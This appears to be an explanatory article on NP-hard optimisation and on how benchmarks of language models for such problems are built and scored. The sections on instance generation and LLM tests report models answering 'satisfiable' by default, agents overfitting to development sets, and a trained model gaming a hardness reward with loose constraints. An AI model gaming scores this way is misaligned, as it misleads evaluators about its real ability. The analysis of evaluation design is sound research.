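# Evaluating language models on NP-hard optimisation problems: what benchmark results can and cannot show about practical algorithm design

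## Why many practical problems are NP-hard and what follows from it

Combinatorial optimisation is the study of how to choose the best arrangement from a finite but usually enormous number of possibilities, for example the order in which a van visits its customers, the shifts of a hospital's nurses or the slots for a university's exams. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues, 2025), a review of 103 studies, lists industrial scheduling, staff rosters, timetabling and the siting of facilities among the field's uses. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which loosely means that nobody knows a method that finds the best answer quickly on every large case, and most theorists believe that no such method exists.

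The same problems have become a popular test for large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that write text and computer code on request. These problems are convenient because a test maker can generate any number of cases, at any size, and a short program can check many of the answers. It is harder to tell whether a good score is evidence of skill at designing algorithms for a haulage firm or a chip maker. That depends first on what NP-hardness rules out.

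### Subset sum, the travelling salesman and the class NP

Subset sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. A list together with its target is an instance, or concrete case, of the problem. For the list 6, 10, 17, 25, 32 and the target 59, the answer is yes, because 10 + 17 + 32 = 59. For the target 60 the answer is no, but no single sum proves it. One has to check all 32 subsets of the list or find an argument that covers them. Each added number doubles the number of subsets, so a list of 100 numbers has about $10^{30}$.

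The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits each city in a set exactly once. Twenty cities allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ round trips. In the 1930s the mathematician Karl Menger was asking whether any method is faster than trying them all, according to *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (Nederlof, 2026), a survey of the fastest known exact methods.

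Complexity theorists sort yes/no problems by how an algorithm's running time grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm always answers correctly in polynomial time, for example within $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps for an input of length $n$. Deciding whether a number is prime is in P, and so is deciding whether a road network has a route between two towns of at most a certain length. The habit of treating "polynomial" as "efficient" owes a good deal to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 used the word "good" to distinguish his method for pairing up the points of a network from trying every pairing. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, describes this as an early episode in a long failure to define efficiency rigorously. The complaint has some force, as the events of October 2026 described below show.

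NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" instance has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For subset sum, the certificate is the subset, which can be checked by adding up its numbers and comparing the total with the target. For the question "is there a round trip of at most 900 km?", the certificate is the trip. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", as people often suppose. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same.

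A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Subset sum and the yes/no version of the travelling salesman problem are examples. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP but need not be in NP itself, so the term also covers the optimisation versions of these problems, where the goal is to find the best solution.

### From yes or no to the best solution

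A dispatcher wants the shortest trip, and knowing only that one under 900 km exists is of little use. Still, finding the shortest trip and answering the yes/no question are about equally hard. Anyone who can find the shortest trip can answer the yes/no question by looking at its length. Conversely, anyone who can answer the yes/no question can find the shortest length by binary search. With 100 cities and whole-number distances of at most 10,000 km, no round trip exceeds 1,000,000 km. The first question is whether a trip of at most 500,000 km exists. The next limit to test is 250,000 km if the answer is yes and 750,000 km if it is no, and each further question halves the remaining range. Twenty questions are enough to find the shortest length, since $2^{20}$ is a little over a million.

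To recover the trip itself, we test the 4,950 direct links between cities one at a time. We make each link longer than the whole optimal trip, check whether a trip of the optimal length still exists, and restore the link's true length only if the answer is no. After all the links have been tested, those still at their true length form a shortest trip. A fast method for the yes/no version would therefore give a fast method for the dispatcher's version, using about 5,000 calls. The same search works for subset sum, where the "find the best" version is to find the largest total that does not exceed the target, as in loading a lorry up to its weight limit.

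The decision and optimisation versions differ in how easily an answer can be checked, which matters for testing. It is quick to check that a trip is shorter than 900 km, but checking that it is the shortest is, as far as anybody knows, about as hard as finding it. Partly for this reason, *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark on 25 NP-complete problems. It also requires the solution itself, because a model could guess a yes-or-no answer.

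### How one problem inherits the hardness of another

The translations in the definition of NP-completeness are called reductions. For example, the partition problem, which is the special case of subset sum where the target is half the total, can be reduced to a scheduling problem. Suppose we want to split the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 into two groups with equal sums. They add up to 10, so each group must sum to 5, and one solution is 3 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 2 + 1. Now suppose the same numbers are the durations, in hours, of six jobs, and we want to finish them all within 5 hours on two identical machines that each do one job at a time. The jobs need ten machine-hours and the two machines have ten machine-hours available, so each machine must take jobs that add up to exactly 5 hours. The schedules that meet the deadline are therefore exactly the splits into two groups with equal sums.

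The translation turns partition into scheduling, so a fast scheduling program that is always correct would also solve partition. Scheduling is therefore at least as hard as partition. A translation in the other direction, from scheduling to partition, would not show that scheduling is hard.

Subset sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, and partition asks whether a list can be split into two parts with equal totals. Subset sum can be translated into partition by adding two numbers to the list, which shows that partition is hard too. Suppose the list is 6, 10, 17, 25, 32, which adds up to 90, and the target is 59. The two new numbers are 2 × 90 − 59 = 121 and 90 + 59 = 149. The longer list adds up to 360, so each part must total 180. The new numbers must go in different parts, because together they make 270. The part containing 121 therefore needs exactly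 59 from the old list, which is the original question. Chains of such translations start from satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved directly that every problem in NP translates into satisfiability. Tens of thousands of problems are now linked in this way, and either all of them have a fast method or none does, as Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

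Practical problems usually inherit their hardness more simply, by containing a hard problem as a special case. In vehicle routing, for example, several vans of limited capacity serve customers from a depot. As Mai (2026) notes in *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time*, if there is a single van large enough for all the goods, this becomes the travelling salesman problem, in the form where the way there and the way back may differ in length. If all travel costs are zero and the number of vans is limited, it becomes bin packing, the problem of deciding whether the goods fit into a given number of boxes. Bin packing with two boxes whose combined capacity equals the total size of the goods is partition again.

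Exam timetabling includes graph colouring as a special case. Each exam is a point, two points are joined if a student sits both exams, and the colours are time slots. A clash-free timetable with three slots is then a colouring with three colours in which joined points differ, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Chip design includes the partition problem in a similar way. Suppose a designer must place rectangular blocks of equal height and widths 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, without turning them, in a region 5 wide and two blocks high. The blocks fit exactly when they can be split into two rows of total width 5, which is the earlier partition example. Real chips and timetables have many more rules, but the general problem remains NP-hard as long as it still includes these cases.

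A practical problem does not always inherit the hardness of the NP-hard problem it resembles. Scheduling a firm's jobs on two machines is trivial if they all take equally long, and a simple check quickly determines whether an exam timetable with only two slots exists. We can therefore conclude little from the resemblance until we know which instances arise in practice.

### What NP-hardness means exactly

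Because the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can find the shortest trip on every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. This does not rule out an algorithm that finds the shortest trip quickly on some instances.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Theorists measure an algorithm by its slowest instance of each size, so one that solves nearly every instance quickly can still count as exponential because of a few hard ones. For subset sum, *Beating Meet-in-the-Middle for Subset Balancing Problems* (2025) reports that algorithms take about $2^{0.283n}$ steps on random lists of $n$ numbers, while the standard bound for the worst list was $2^{n/2}$. For 100 numbers, the two differ by a factor of about three million, ignoring constants.

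NP-hardness also concerns problems whose instances can grow without limit, so no single instance or finite collection of instances is NP-hard. A benchmark of 1,000 instances with 50 cities each is formally an easy problem, because a stored list of 1,000 answers solves it.

An algorithm can have a much better growth rate than exhaustive search and still be no faster in practice. Theorists had long relied on the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption of the field that is stronger than P ≠ NP. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas made of clauses with three variables each, needs $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*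 (2026) followed within days. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* then showed from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The refutation therefore does not help solve any formula that a computer could store.

The refutation also did not speed up the two problems discussed here, subset sum and the travelling salesman problem. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow notes that translating either problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. However, lower bounds that depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis are no longer justified by it. Nederlof's survey, from January 2026, used the hypothesis to derive that none of its problems has an algorithm with running time $2^{o(n)}$, meaning an exponent that grows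 more slowly than $n$. That conclusion may well be true, but it no longer follows from the refuted hypothesis.

All of this is conditional on P ≠ NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is less sure about the timing. Shortly after AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. It had been 97 per cent before the exponential time hypothesis was refuted and 95 per cent afterwards.

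Some reasons for this confidence are better than others. Gasarch gives two in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): many people have looked for a fast method and failed, and a fast method for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. He finds the second more compelling, and events have supported him. People had also tried for decades to beat the standard running times for two much easier problems, 3SUM (do three numbers in a list add up to zero?) and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points, and in October 2026 both times were beaten.

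Whether P equals NP also matters less to a dispatcher than the question's fame suggests. Fortnow observes that even if P = NP, the algorithm that shows it could be too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

### Methods that work all the same

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem can be fast, exact and fully general at once. Known methods differ in which of these properties they lack.

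Subset sum with moderate numbers can be solved with a table. The method goes through the list and records every total up to the target that some subset reaches. With the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and the target 5, the reachable totals are 0 and 3 after the first number, 0, 1, 3 and 4 after the second, and everything from 0 to 5 after the third, so the answer is yes. The work is proportional to $n$ times the target, which is about a million entries for 100 numbers and a target of 10,000. This is not polynomial in the length of the input, because each extra digit in the target makes the table about ten times larger. Mai makes the same point about routing methods whose tables grow with the capacity of the vans. Measuring the goods in units a thousand times finer leaves the possible routes unchanged but multiplies the bound on the running time by a thousand.

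When the numbers are long but few, it helps to split the list in half, as Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni did in 1974. Their method computes all the sums each half can produce, sorts one of the two collections, and for every sum in the other looks up the amount still needed to reach the target. For 40 numbers this means about two million sums instead of a trillion subsets, and in general it takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps. Nobody improved the exponent for half a century. Then in October 2026 OpenAI reached $2^{0.49n}$, and *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (Li and Ye, 2026) independently lowered the exponent's coefficient from $1/2$ to $1/2 - 1/450000$. The second improvement halves the number of steps only when the list has 450,000 numbers. Theorists value such results because they show that the coefficient can go below $1/2$, but they don't change which program to choose for 60 numbers.

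Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp developed the corresponding method for the travelling salesman problem in the 1960s. For every set of cities and every last city in it, the method stores only the length of the shortest path from the start through that set, since the order of the earlier stops no longer matters. This takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps, or some 400 million for 20 cities. It also takes exponential space, which *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (2026) calls a greater practical obstacle than exponential time. Whether any algorithm beats $2^n$ in general was still open when Mai's paper appeared on 30 November 2026. Mai proved that vehicle routing can also be solved in about $2^n$ steps, however large the numbers in the input, but did not compare the algorithm with practical solvers.

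An exact solver finds the best solution and proves that it is the best, given enough time. The best-known exact solver for the travelling salesman problem is Concorde, by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook. It first allows a tour to use fractions of a link, which gives a problem that computers solve fast and whose solution is never longer than the shortest real tour. Then it adds constraints that every real tour satisfies but the fractional solution violates. When such constraints no longer help, it splits the problem into cases. Concorde proved that a tour through 85,900 points of a chip layout is optimal, a size at which $2^n$ has more than 25,000 digits. This does not guarantee that it can solve another instance of that size, or even one of 5,000 points, in a reasonable time.

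Another option is to accept an inexact solution with a guaranteed bound on its error. For subset sum, an algorithm that builds up the reachable totals and discards those very close to another can come within any chosen percentage of the best total in polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem is harder to approximate. If a detour is never shorter than the direct route, a method that Nicos Christofides found in 1976 builds a trip at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. *TSP integrality gap via 2-edge-connected multisubgraph problem under coincident IP optima* (2025) reports that this factor stood for nearly fifty years, until Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan improved it slightly; the best factor is now $1.5 - 10^{-34}$.

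*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) proves a limit from the other side, showing that it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor below 111/110. The proof uses an improved building block for a reduction, found with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic score determines which ones are kept. A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within 50 per cent of the optimum, but none can guarantee one within 0.9 per cent unless P = NP. Existing theory does not settle what is possible in the wide range between.

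Most programs used in practice for NP-hard problems are heuristics, which aim for good solutions in reasonable time without guaranteeing the best one. For example, a heuristic for planning a trip through a set of cities might always go to the nearest unvisited city, then keep replacing pairs of links between cities wherever that shortens the trip. Da Ros and colleagues observe that many applications need only a good feasible solution (one that satisfies all the constraints), without a certificate that it is optimal. They also note that exact methods have widely accepted solvers such as Gurobi, CPLEX and OR-Tools, whereas researchers who want a heuristic still tend to write their own.

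### Three tasks for a language model

A benchmark can test a model on an NP-hard problem in three ways, and the theory applies differently to each. In direct answering, the model receives one instance and writes out the solution as text, without running code. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues works this way, with one program generating an instance that has at least one solution and another checking the model's answer. Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems over problems in P because a model with access to code could simply run a known algorithm for a problem in P. This reasoning holds for instances that grow without limit, but a short program can solve a subset sum instance with 50 numbers by splitting the list. Such an instance is difficult for the model because it has to do the search in prose.

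In solver writing, the model writes a program, which the testers run on many instances. The program can use textbook methods, such as a dynamic programming table or a split list, or call a solver such as Gurobi. Da Ros and colleagues describe the steps as turning a description in ordinary language into variables, constraints and an objective, writing the code, and checking the result against the real situation. A model can make a mistake at any of these steps, and it can also get them all right without designing a new algorithm.

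The remaining task is to improve a solver that already works. The model is usually part of a coding agent, which can edit files, run programs and revise its work based on the results, and the existing solver is the baseline it has to beat. A program that found the shortest trip on every instance in polynomial time would prove P = NP, so it would be unreasonable for a test to require one. Shortening the routes that a particular firm drives on a particular kind of day by half a per cent would not contradict any theorem, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model can do it.

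## How test instances are made and why size is not difficulty

To test a language model on an NP-hard problem, test makers can draw instances at random, build them around a planted solution (one they choose beforehand), take them from a public library, or collect them from a firm's own operations. Benchmarks usually describe their instances by size, such as 50 numbers or 100 cities, but larger random instances are often no harder than smaller ones.

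### Random instances and the density of subset sum

Suppose we draw 20 whole numbers between 1 and 100 and ask whether some of them add up to a target near half their total. The numbers have $2^{20}$ subsets, about a million, but no subset adds up to more than 2,000, so there are at most 2,001 possible sums. The sums also cluster around half the total, with a standard deviation of about 130, so roughly 3,000 subsets add up to a target there. About one randomly chosen subset in 330 is therefore a solution, which makes this instance trivial even though subset sum is NP-complete.

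If we draw the 20 numbers from 1 to a million instead, the sums of the same million subsets are spread over millions of possible values, and a target near half the total has about 0.3 solutions on average. Usually no subset works, and if one does, it is the only one among a million. The list is as long as before but much harder to search.

The usual measure of this difference is the density of an instance with numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

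$$d = \frac{n}{\log_2 \max_i a_i}$$

Density is the count of numbers divided by the length of the largest one in binary digits. The first list has a density of about 3 and the second a density of about 1. Theorists suspect that instances with density close to 1 are very hard, according to *Fractal and Multi-Fractal Analysis for A Family of Subset Sum Functions* (2018). *Dense Subset Sum may be the hardest* (2015) gives some support for this. It proves that a very fast method for densities of 1.003 and above would solve every subset sum instance in about $2^{0.49991n}$ steps. This would have beaten the $2^{n/2}$ barrier, which stood for another eleven years.

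Subset-sum instances get easier at high density because many subsets have the same sum. *Certificate-Sensitive Subset Sum* (2025) reports experiments with 100 numbers drawn from small ranges, the smallest being 1 to 4,096. When a list from that range is split in half, each half has about $10^{15}$ subsets but at most 204,801 different sums. Across the densities tested, the running time grew in proportion to the number of different sums.

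Very low density also makes instances easier. Lattice methods look for whole-number multiples of the listed numbers that add up to the target. When the numbers are very long, combinations with small multiples almost never reach the target by chance. The wanted subset, where every multiple is 0 or 1, therefore corresponds to an unusually short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. As *Branching proofs of infeasibility in low density subset sum problems* (2008) recounts, a program that always found the shortest vector would solve almost all solvable instances with density below 0.9408. No known fast algorithm always finds it, so polynomial-time guarantees apply only when the numbers are much longer.

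Low density does not help every method. *On the Hardness of Almost All Subset Sum Problems by Ordinary Branch-and-Bound* (2020) proves that almost all low-density instances are hard for a method that splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot succeed. A short list is easy for a computer even at a density of 1, because the computer can go through a million subsets in a fraction of a second, so density matters when we compare lists of the same length.

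Generators for language-model benchmarks do not always control for this. *NP-Engine* (2025) and *Forge* (2026), two projects that train models on generated NP-hard problems, grade the difficulty of subset sum by the count of numbers, the typical size of the solution and the range of the values. The count and the range determine the density, so adding numbers without widening their range can make the target easier to hit. Both projects also require the solution with the most numbers. For the list 2, 3, 7, 8, 5 and the target 10, the right answer is 2 + 3 + 5, not 2 + 8. A guess that hits the target may therefore be wrong, but a table of reachable totals still solves the problem if it also stores the largest count for each total.

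Random travelling salesman instances can become easier as they grow. Suppose the distance in each direction between two cities is a random whole number from 1 to 100. With ten cities, the shortest trip has to use some long links. With many thousands, each city has many others at distance 1, and almost certainly some trip uses only such links. Its length equals the number of cities, and no trip can be shorter. David Johnson, who wrote a classic essay on testing algorithms, used random distance tables like these as his example when warning that unstructured instances "may actively mislead us as to the difficulty of the problem".

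### Planted solutions

The answer to a random instance is not known when the instance is generated. An exact solver can find it if the instance is small enough. Planting a solution, which means building the instance so that a chosen answer is correct, works at any size. In the experiments of *Inverse Quadratic Decay in Random Subset Sum* (2026), the program includes each number in a subset with probability one half and uses the subset's sum as the target. The test maker then knows that a solution exists without solving the instance. The checker must still accept any subset with the right sum, because at high density thousands of subsets have that sum.

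If every instance has a planted solution, however, the test cannot measure whether a model recognises when no solution exists. Planting can also make the solution easier to find. A satisfiability formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each of which needs at least one of its parts to be true. To plant a solution, we fix the values of the variables and discard every random clause that these values violate. A clause on three variables can have its "nots" in eight patterns. The planted values violate one of them, and in four of the remaining seven a given variable appears in the form that agrees with its planted value. In a formula with many clauses, we can therefore often recover the solution by counting whether each variable appears more often with or without "not". For the travelling salesman problem, placing the cities on a circle gives a known shortest trip for any number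 of cities, but anyone who notices the circle can find that trip by following it.

### The threshold in random 3-SAT

The effect of density is sharper in random 3-SAT formulas, which have three variables in each clause. An assignment of true and false to the variables violates a random clause with probability 1/8, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has on average $2^n (7/8)^m$ satisfying assignments. With 10 variables, that average is about 71 of the 1,024 possible assignments for 20 clauses, about 3 for 43 clauses, and about 0.09 for 70 clauses.

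Whether a large formula is satisfiable depends mainly on the ratio $m/n$. Below a ratio of about 4.267 almost every formula is satisfiable, and above it almost none is. This sudden change is called a phase transition. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, recounts how Carenini and then OpenAI proved this year that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length from three upwards. Earlier proofs covered only length two and very large lengths, so for other lengths the threshold might have kept shifting as formulas grew. The figure 4.267 came from a non-rigorous method in physics. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, have since proved that the threshold for 3-SAT is at most 4.26678.

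Solvers need the most time near the threshold, because solutions are plentiful far below it and contradictions appear quickly far above it. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, timed three solvers on random formulas with 200 variables and counted only the fastest. A formula with 854 clauses, at the threshold, took 0.94 seconds, while a typical formula with 1,000 clauses took about 0.01 seconds.

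### Language models near the threshold

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) used the phase transition to test five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. In this experiment, only R1 wrote a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The test used about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables and ratios from 1 to 11. In the main version, each clause became a diner who likes some dishes and dislikes others. The model had to choose which dishes to order so that every diner had at least one wish met, or return empty lists if no choice worked.

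The other four models were accurate at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10 per cent around the threshold. R1 was more accurate around the threshold than the others were in the easy regions. Its written steps resembled a tree search with backtracking, though it often stopped before checking every possibility and once overlooked one of 48 clauses.

The drop does not show that the formulas were hard for a solver, because ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly. A likelier explanation is that fewer guesses succeed near the threshold. Hazra and colleagues found that the four models' accuracy rose with the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, while R1's hardly changed. At high ratios nearly every formula is unsatisfiable, so a model that returns empty lists for any long menu will usually be right. When GPT-4 Turbo, an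 older model, only had to translate the menus into formulas for the solver MiniSat, accuracy was nearly 100 per cent at every ratio.

A later test did not reproduce the easy-hard-easy pattern. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5, formulas with 75 variables at five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, with 320 formulas at each. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula, so they were nearly always right at 3.5 and nearly always wrong from 5.0 upwards. Their accuracy therefore reflects this habit and shows little about difficulty. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o1 did clearly better at high ratios, but neither reproduced the sharp change at the threshold. In *SATBench* (2025), which turns formulas into puzzles, average accuracy on the hard set was also higher for satisfiable cases (67.3 per cent) than for unsatisfiable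 ones (39.3 per cent).

Zhang and colleagues built pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differ by a single small edit, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 50 per cent on accuracy but zero on pairs. GPT-5 got 79 per cent of pairs right at 25 variables and 35 per cent at 50. At 50 variables, only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) uses another check against models that default to "satisfiable", requiring a satisfying assignment whenever the model gives that answer.

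Solver effort might be a better guide than the ratio to what models find difficult. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested this with two families of unsatisfiable formulas that have nearly the same ratio. Each formula encodes an impossible parity puzzle on a network. At about 60 variables, a standard solver hit a median of 5,550 dead ends on well-connected networks and 117 on ladder-shaped ones. Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on the ladders and Mistral Large 3 was 17 points more accurate, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. The formulas given to the models had only 12 to 30 variables, and at up to 24 variables the solver's effort differed between the two families by a factor of about 3.5, so larger formulas might give a different result.

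*SATURN* (2025), a paper on training models with satisfiability puzzles, reports that a solver-like transition is hardly observable in models. Its difficulty estimate, based on clause length and the numbers of variables and clauses, explained about 70 per cent of the variation in two models' success. Stronger models have since overtaken all those used in these tests, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest systems. The problem with the answer "satisfiable" remains in any test that asks only for a verdict.

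### Public libraries and industrial data

TSPLIB, a collection of travelling salesman instances that Gerhard Reinelt published in 1991, avoids one problem of random generation because its shortest trips are already known and proved optimal. A test maker can easily calculate the gap between any new trip and the shortest one. Libraries also let newcomers compare their methods with decades of published results. But a method may do well because it was tuned to a small set that everyone uses, as Fravel and colleagues point out, and the set becomes less challenging as solvers improve.

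A library may also have few instances of middling difficulty. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) examined public integer programs, including 60 with 111 to 500 variables in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can be fractional. Most of these 60 were either trivial, needing about ten subproblems, or came close to the limit of 50,000. An average over such a set mainly reflects its mix of easy and hard instances.

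Industrial data have the structure that matters to the firm, such as customers clustered in towns or machines that nobody may run at night. A checker can test whether a plan satisfies every rule in the file, but planners often know rules that nobody has written down. Large instances may have no proved optimum, and firms rarely publish their data. When Hiermann and colleagues introduced a routing problem for electric vans in 2016, they had to create the instances themselves. Instances from industry are not necessarily hard. Fravel and colleagues measured the difficulty of 498 formulas, each with at most 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, from the archive of the SAT Competitions, which are contests for satisfiability solvers. None of the formulas from applications was nearly as hard as the hardest ones that Fravel and colleagues made themselves.

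### Searching for hard instances

They made those formulas by searching for instances that maximise difficulty. A general-purpose optimisation program proposes an instance, the solver runs on it, and the running time is the score that guides the next proposal. A full search repeats this 100,000 times per run. The method needs no theory of what makes an instance hard. For formulas with 200 variables and up to 1,000 clauses, the search could choose the number of clauses, and the hardest formula it found had a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.4, just above the threshold. That formula took 11.1 seconds to solve, against 0.94 seconds for the random one at the threshold, so the ratio explains only part of the difficulty.

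For the travelling salesman problem, they searched over the 190 distances between 20 cities and timed Concorde, the exact solver described above. A seed is a number that fixes the solver's random choices, and the table gives median times on seeds that the search had not used.

| Instance | Cities | Concorde time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest of the random instances with cities in the plane | 20 | 0.07 |
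| Hardest of the instances with random distances | 20 | 0.79 |
| gr229, the hardest of 58 TSPLIB instances with up to 300 cities | 229 | 2.24 |
| Found by search, distances up to 1,000 | 20 | 7.99 |
| Hardest solved instance from Hard-TSPLIB | 20 | 28.7 |

Hard-TSPLIB contains instances designed to exploit a weakness of the solver Concorde. Concorde starts from a fractional trip, which in these instances is much shorter than any real trip, so it must split the problem into many cases. It failed to solve 23 of 40 such instances, with 10 to 76 cities, within 60 seconds. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong had earlier designed instances with cities in the plane that take Concorde over a million times longer than TSPLIB instances of similar size.

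These instances are hard for Concorde, but 20-city instances are not hard in general. The Bellman–Held–Karp method solves any of them in about a second on a modern computer. Difficulty also depends on whether the solver must prove that its trip is the shortest. On the instance that took 7.99 seconds, a simple heuristic that swaps pairs of links came within 1 per cent of the shortest trip in 262 of 300 starts, so the time went mostly into proving optimality. This instance would be easy on a benchmark that scores only the length of a model's trip.

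Fravel and colleagues found that difficulty also depends on the solver in scheduling. CP-SAT took 18.2 seconds to solve an instance with six jobs and four machines that had been bred to be hard for it, while another solver, CP Optimizer, took 0.33 seconds. Rating an instance by the fastest time among several solvers helps, but the instance may still be easy for a solver that wasn't included.

Singla and colleagues trained language models to write hard instances. A model writes an integer program and the solver SCIP attempts it. The reward rises with the number of subproblems SCIP explores and with the gap that remains after its first round of tightening. The reward has to exclude false hardness, because models can slow a solver by making the instance larger, using badly scaled numbers or stating a constraint so loosely that the solver's first bound is useless. An earlier model, trained against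 the solver HiGHS with a reward measured before the tightening step, wrote such loose constraints. HiGHS solved at most 6 per cent of its instances without splitting them into cases, while SCIP and Gurobi solved between a third and over half that way.

With the corrected reward, the larger model generated facility-location instances (where to open depots and which customers each serves) that needed 1.7 to 5 times as many subproblems as the untrained model's. Its instances remained harder than the untrained model's under Gurobi and HiGHS, except for a tie on the smallest facility-location instances under Gurobi. But instances of a third problem, multiple knapsack, stayed easy, and the team trained each version only once.

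### Memorised instances and the held-out split

Public instances have a further disadvantage for testing language models. The shortest trip through the 52 Berlin locations of the TSPLIB instance berlin52 has length 7,542, and this number appears in many papers and code repositories. A model trained on web text may have memorised it, and the training data may also include the trip itself. The model could then recall the solution in direct answering, or in solver writing produce a program with settings that other people tuned on the same instance.

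The simplest defence is to change how an instance is written. Renumbering the cities or rotating the map changes the text but leaves the shortest trip the same. Verma did this with pigeonhole formulas, textbook examples stating that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with one pigeon each. Llama 3.3 judged every formula correctly in its standard form, but only 6.7 per cent of the versions with renamed variables and shuffled clauses. Llama 4 got none right in the standard form and 6.7 per cent in the altered one. Recognition of the textbook form would explain Llama 3.3's result, but a separate test for such recognition fell short of the standard Verma had set in advance.

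A stronger defence is to generate new instances for each test, as *BeyondBench* (2025) does. A freshly drawn formula cannot be in the training data word for word, but the model may have trained on many similar ones. Anyone can run a public generator a million times and train a model on the results, as *NP-Engine* and *Forge* do with their own generators. Such training may teach a general method of search, or it may teach habits that suit one distribution, such as assuming that the target of a subset sum is always reachable and lies near half the total. New instances from the same generator cannot distinguish the two, so the test also needs instances with a different density or from a different source.

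A coding agent can also overfit to newly generated instances during the test itself, because it may try hundreds of versions of a heuristic and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 100 versions are equally good, and chance shifts each one's measured average gap by about half a percentage point. The one with the best score will then look about 1.25 points better than it is. The usual remedy is to split the instances into a development set, on which the agent can check its scores any number of times, and a held-out set, which stays hidden until the work is finished and is used only for the final score.

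In a search for hard travelling salesman instances, one instance took Concorde 9.97 seconds on the seven seeds used during the search but 1.31 seconds on new seeds. The search had partly selected for bad luck on those seven seeds, so only the second figure measures how hard the instance is for Concorde in general.

A held-out set loses its value if its scores guide further changes, because it then becomes another development set. It also protects only against overfitting to particular instances. If the development and held-out sets come from the same generator, a heuristic tuned to that generator will do well on both. A firm that plans deliveries would do better to develop on one period's orders and test on orders from a later period, when its customers and volumes have changed.

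## What a solution is scored against

A short program can check that a tour (a round trip) visits every city once and add up its length, but the length alone does not show whether the tour is good. A tour of length 7,600 through the 52 locations of berlin52 is good because the shortest one has length 7,542. For a fresh instance with a million cities, nobody can supply the shortest length, so a test maker has to compare the tour with something else. The choice of reference, and of the formula that turns the comparison into a score, can change which of two models ranks higher even when their answers stay the same.

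### Why it is hard to certify a shortest tour

On 10 December 2024 Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. An hour later his heuristic program LKH had found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, and the next day he had one of 15,386,177 seconds. The second tour was optimal, and the first was 0.09 per cent longer. The proof of optimality took until March 2025 and about 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*.

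A single shorter tour proves that a given tour is not the shortest, and anyone can check it by adding up distances. Proving that a tour is the shortest requires ruling out all the others. Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved in a 1982 textbook that deciding whether a given tour is the shortest is coNP-complete, as *NPC Pill #2* notes. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs, and coNP is the equivalent class for "no" answers. If every shortest tour had a short proof that it is the shortest, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most theorists doubt.

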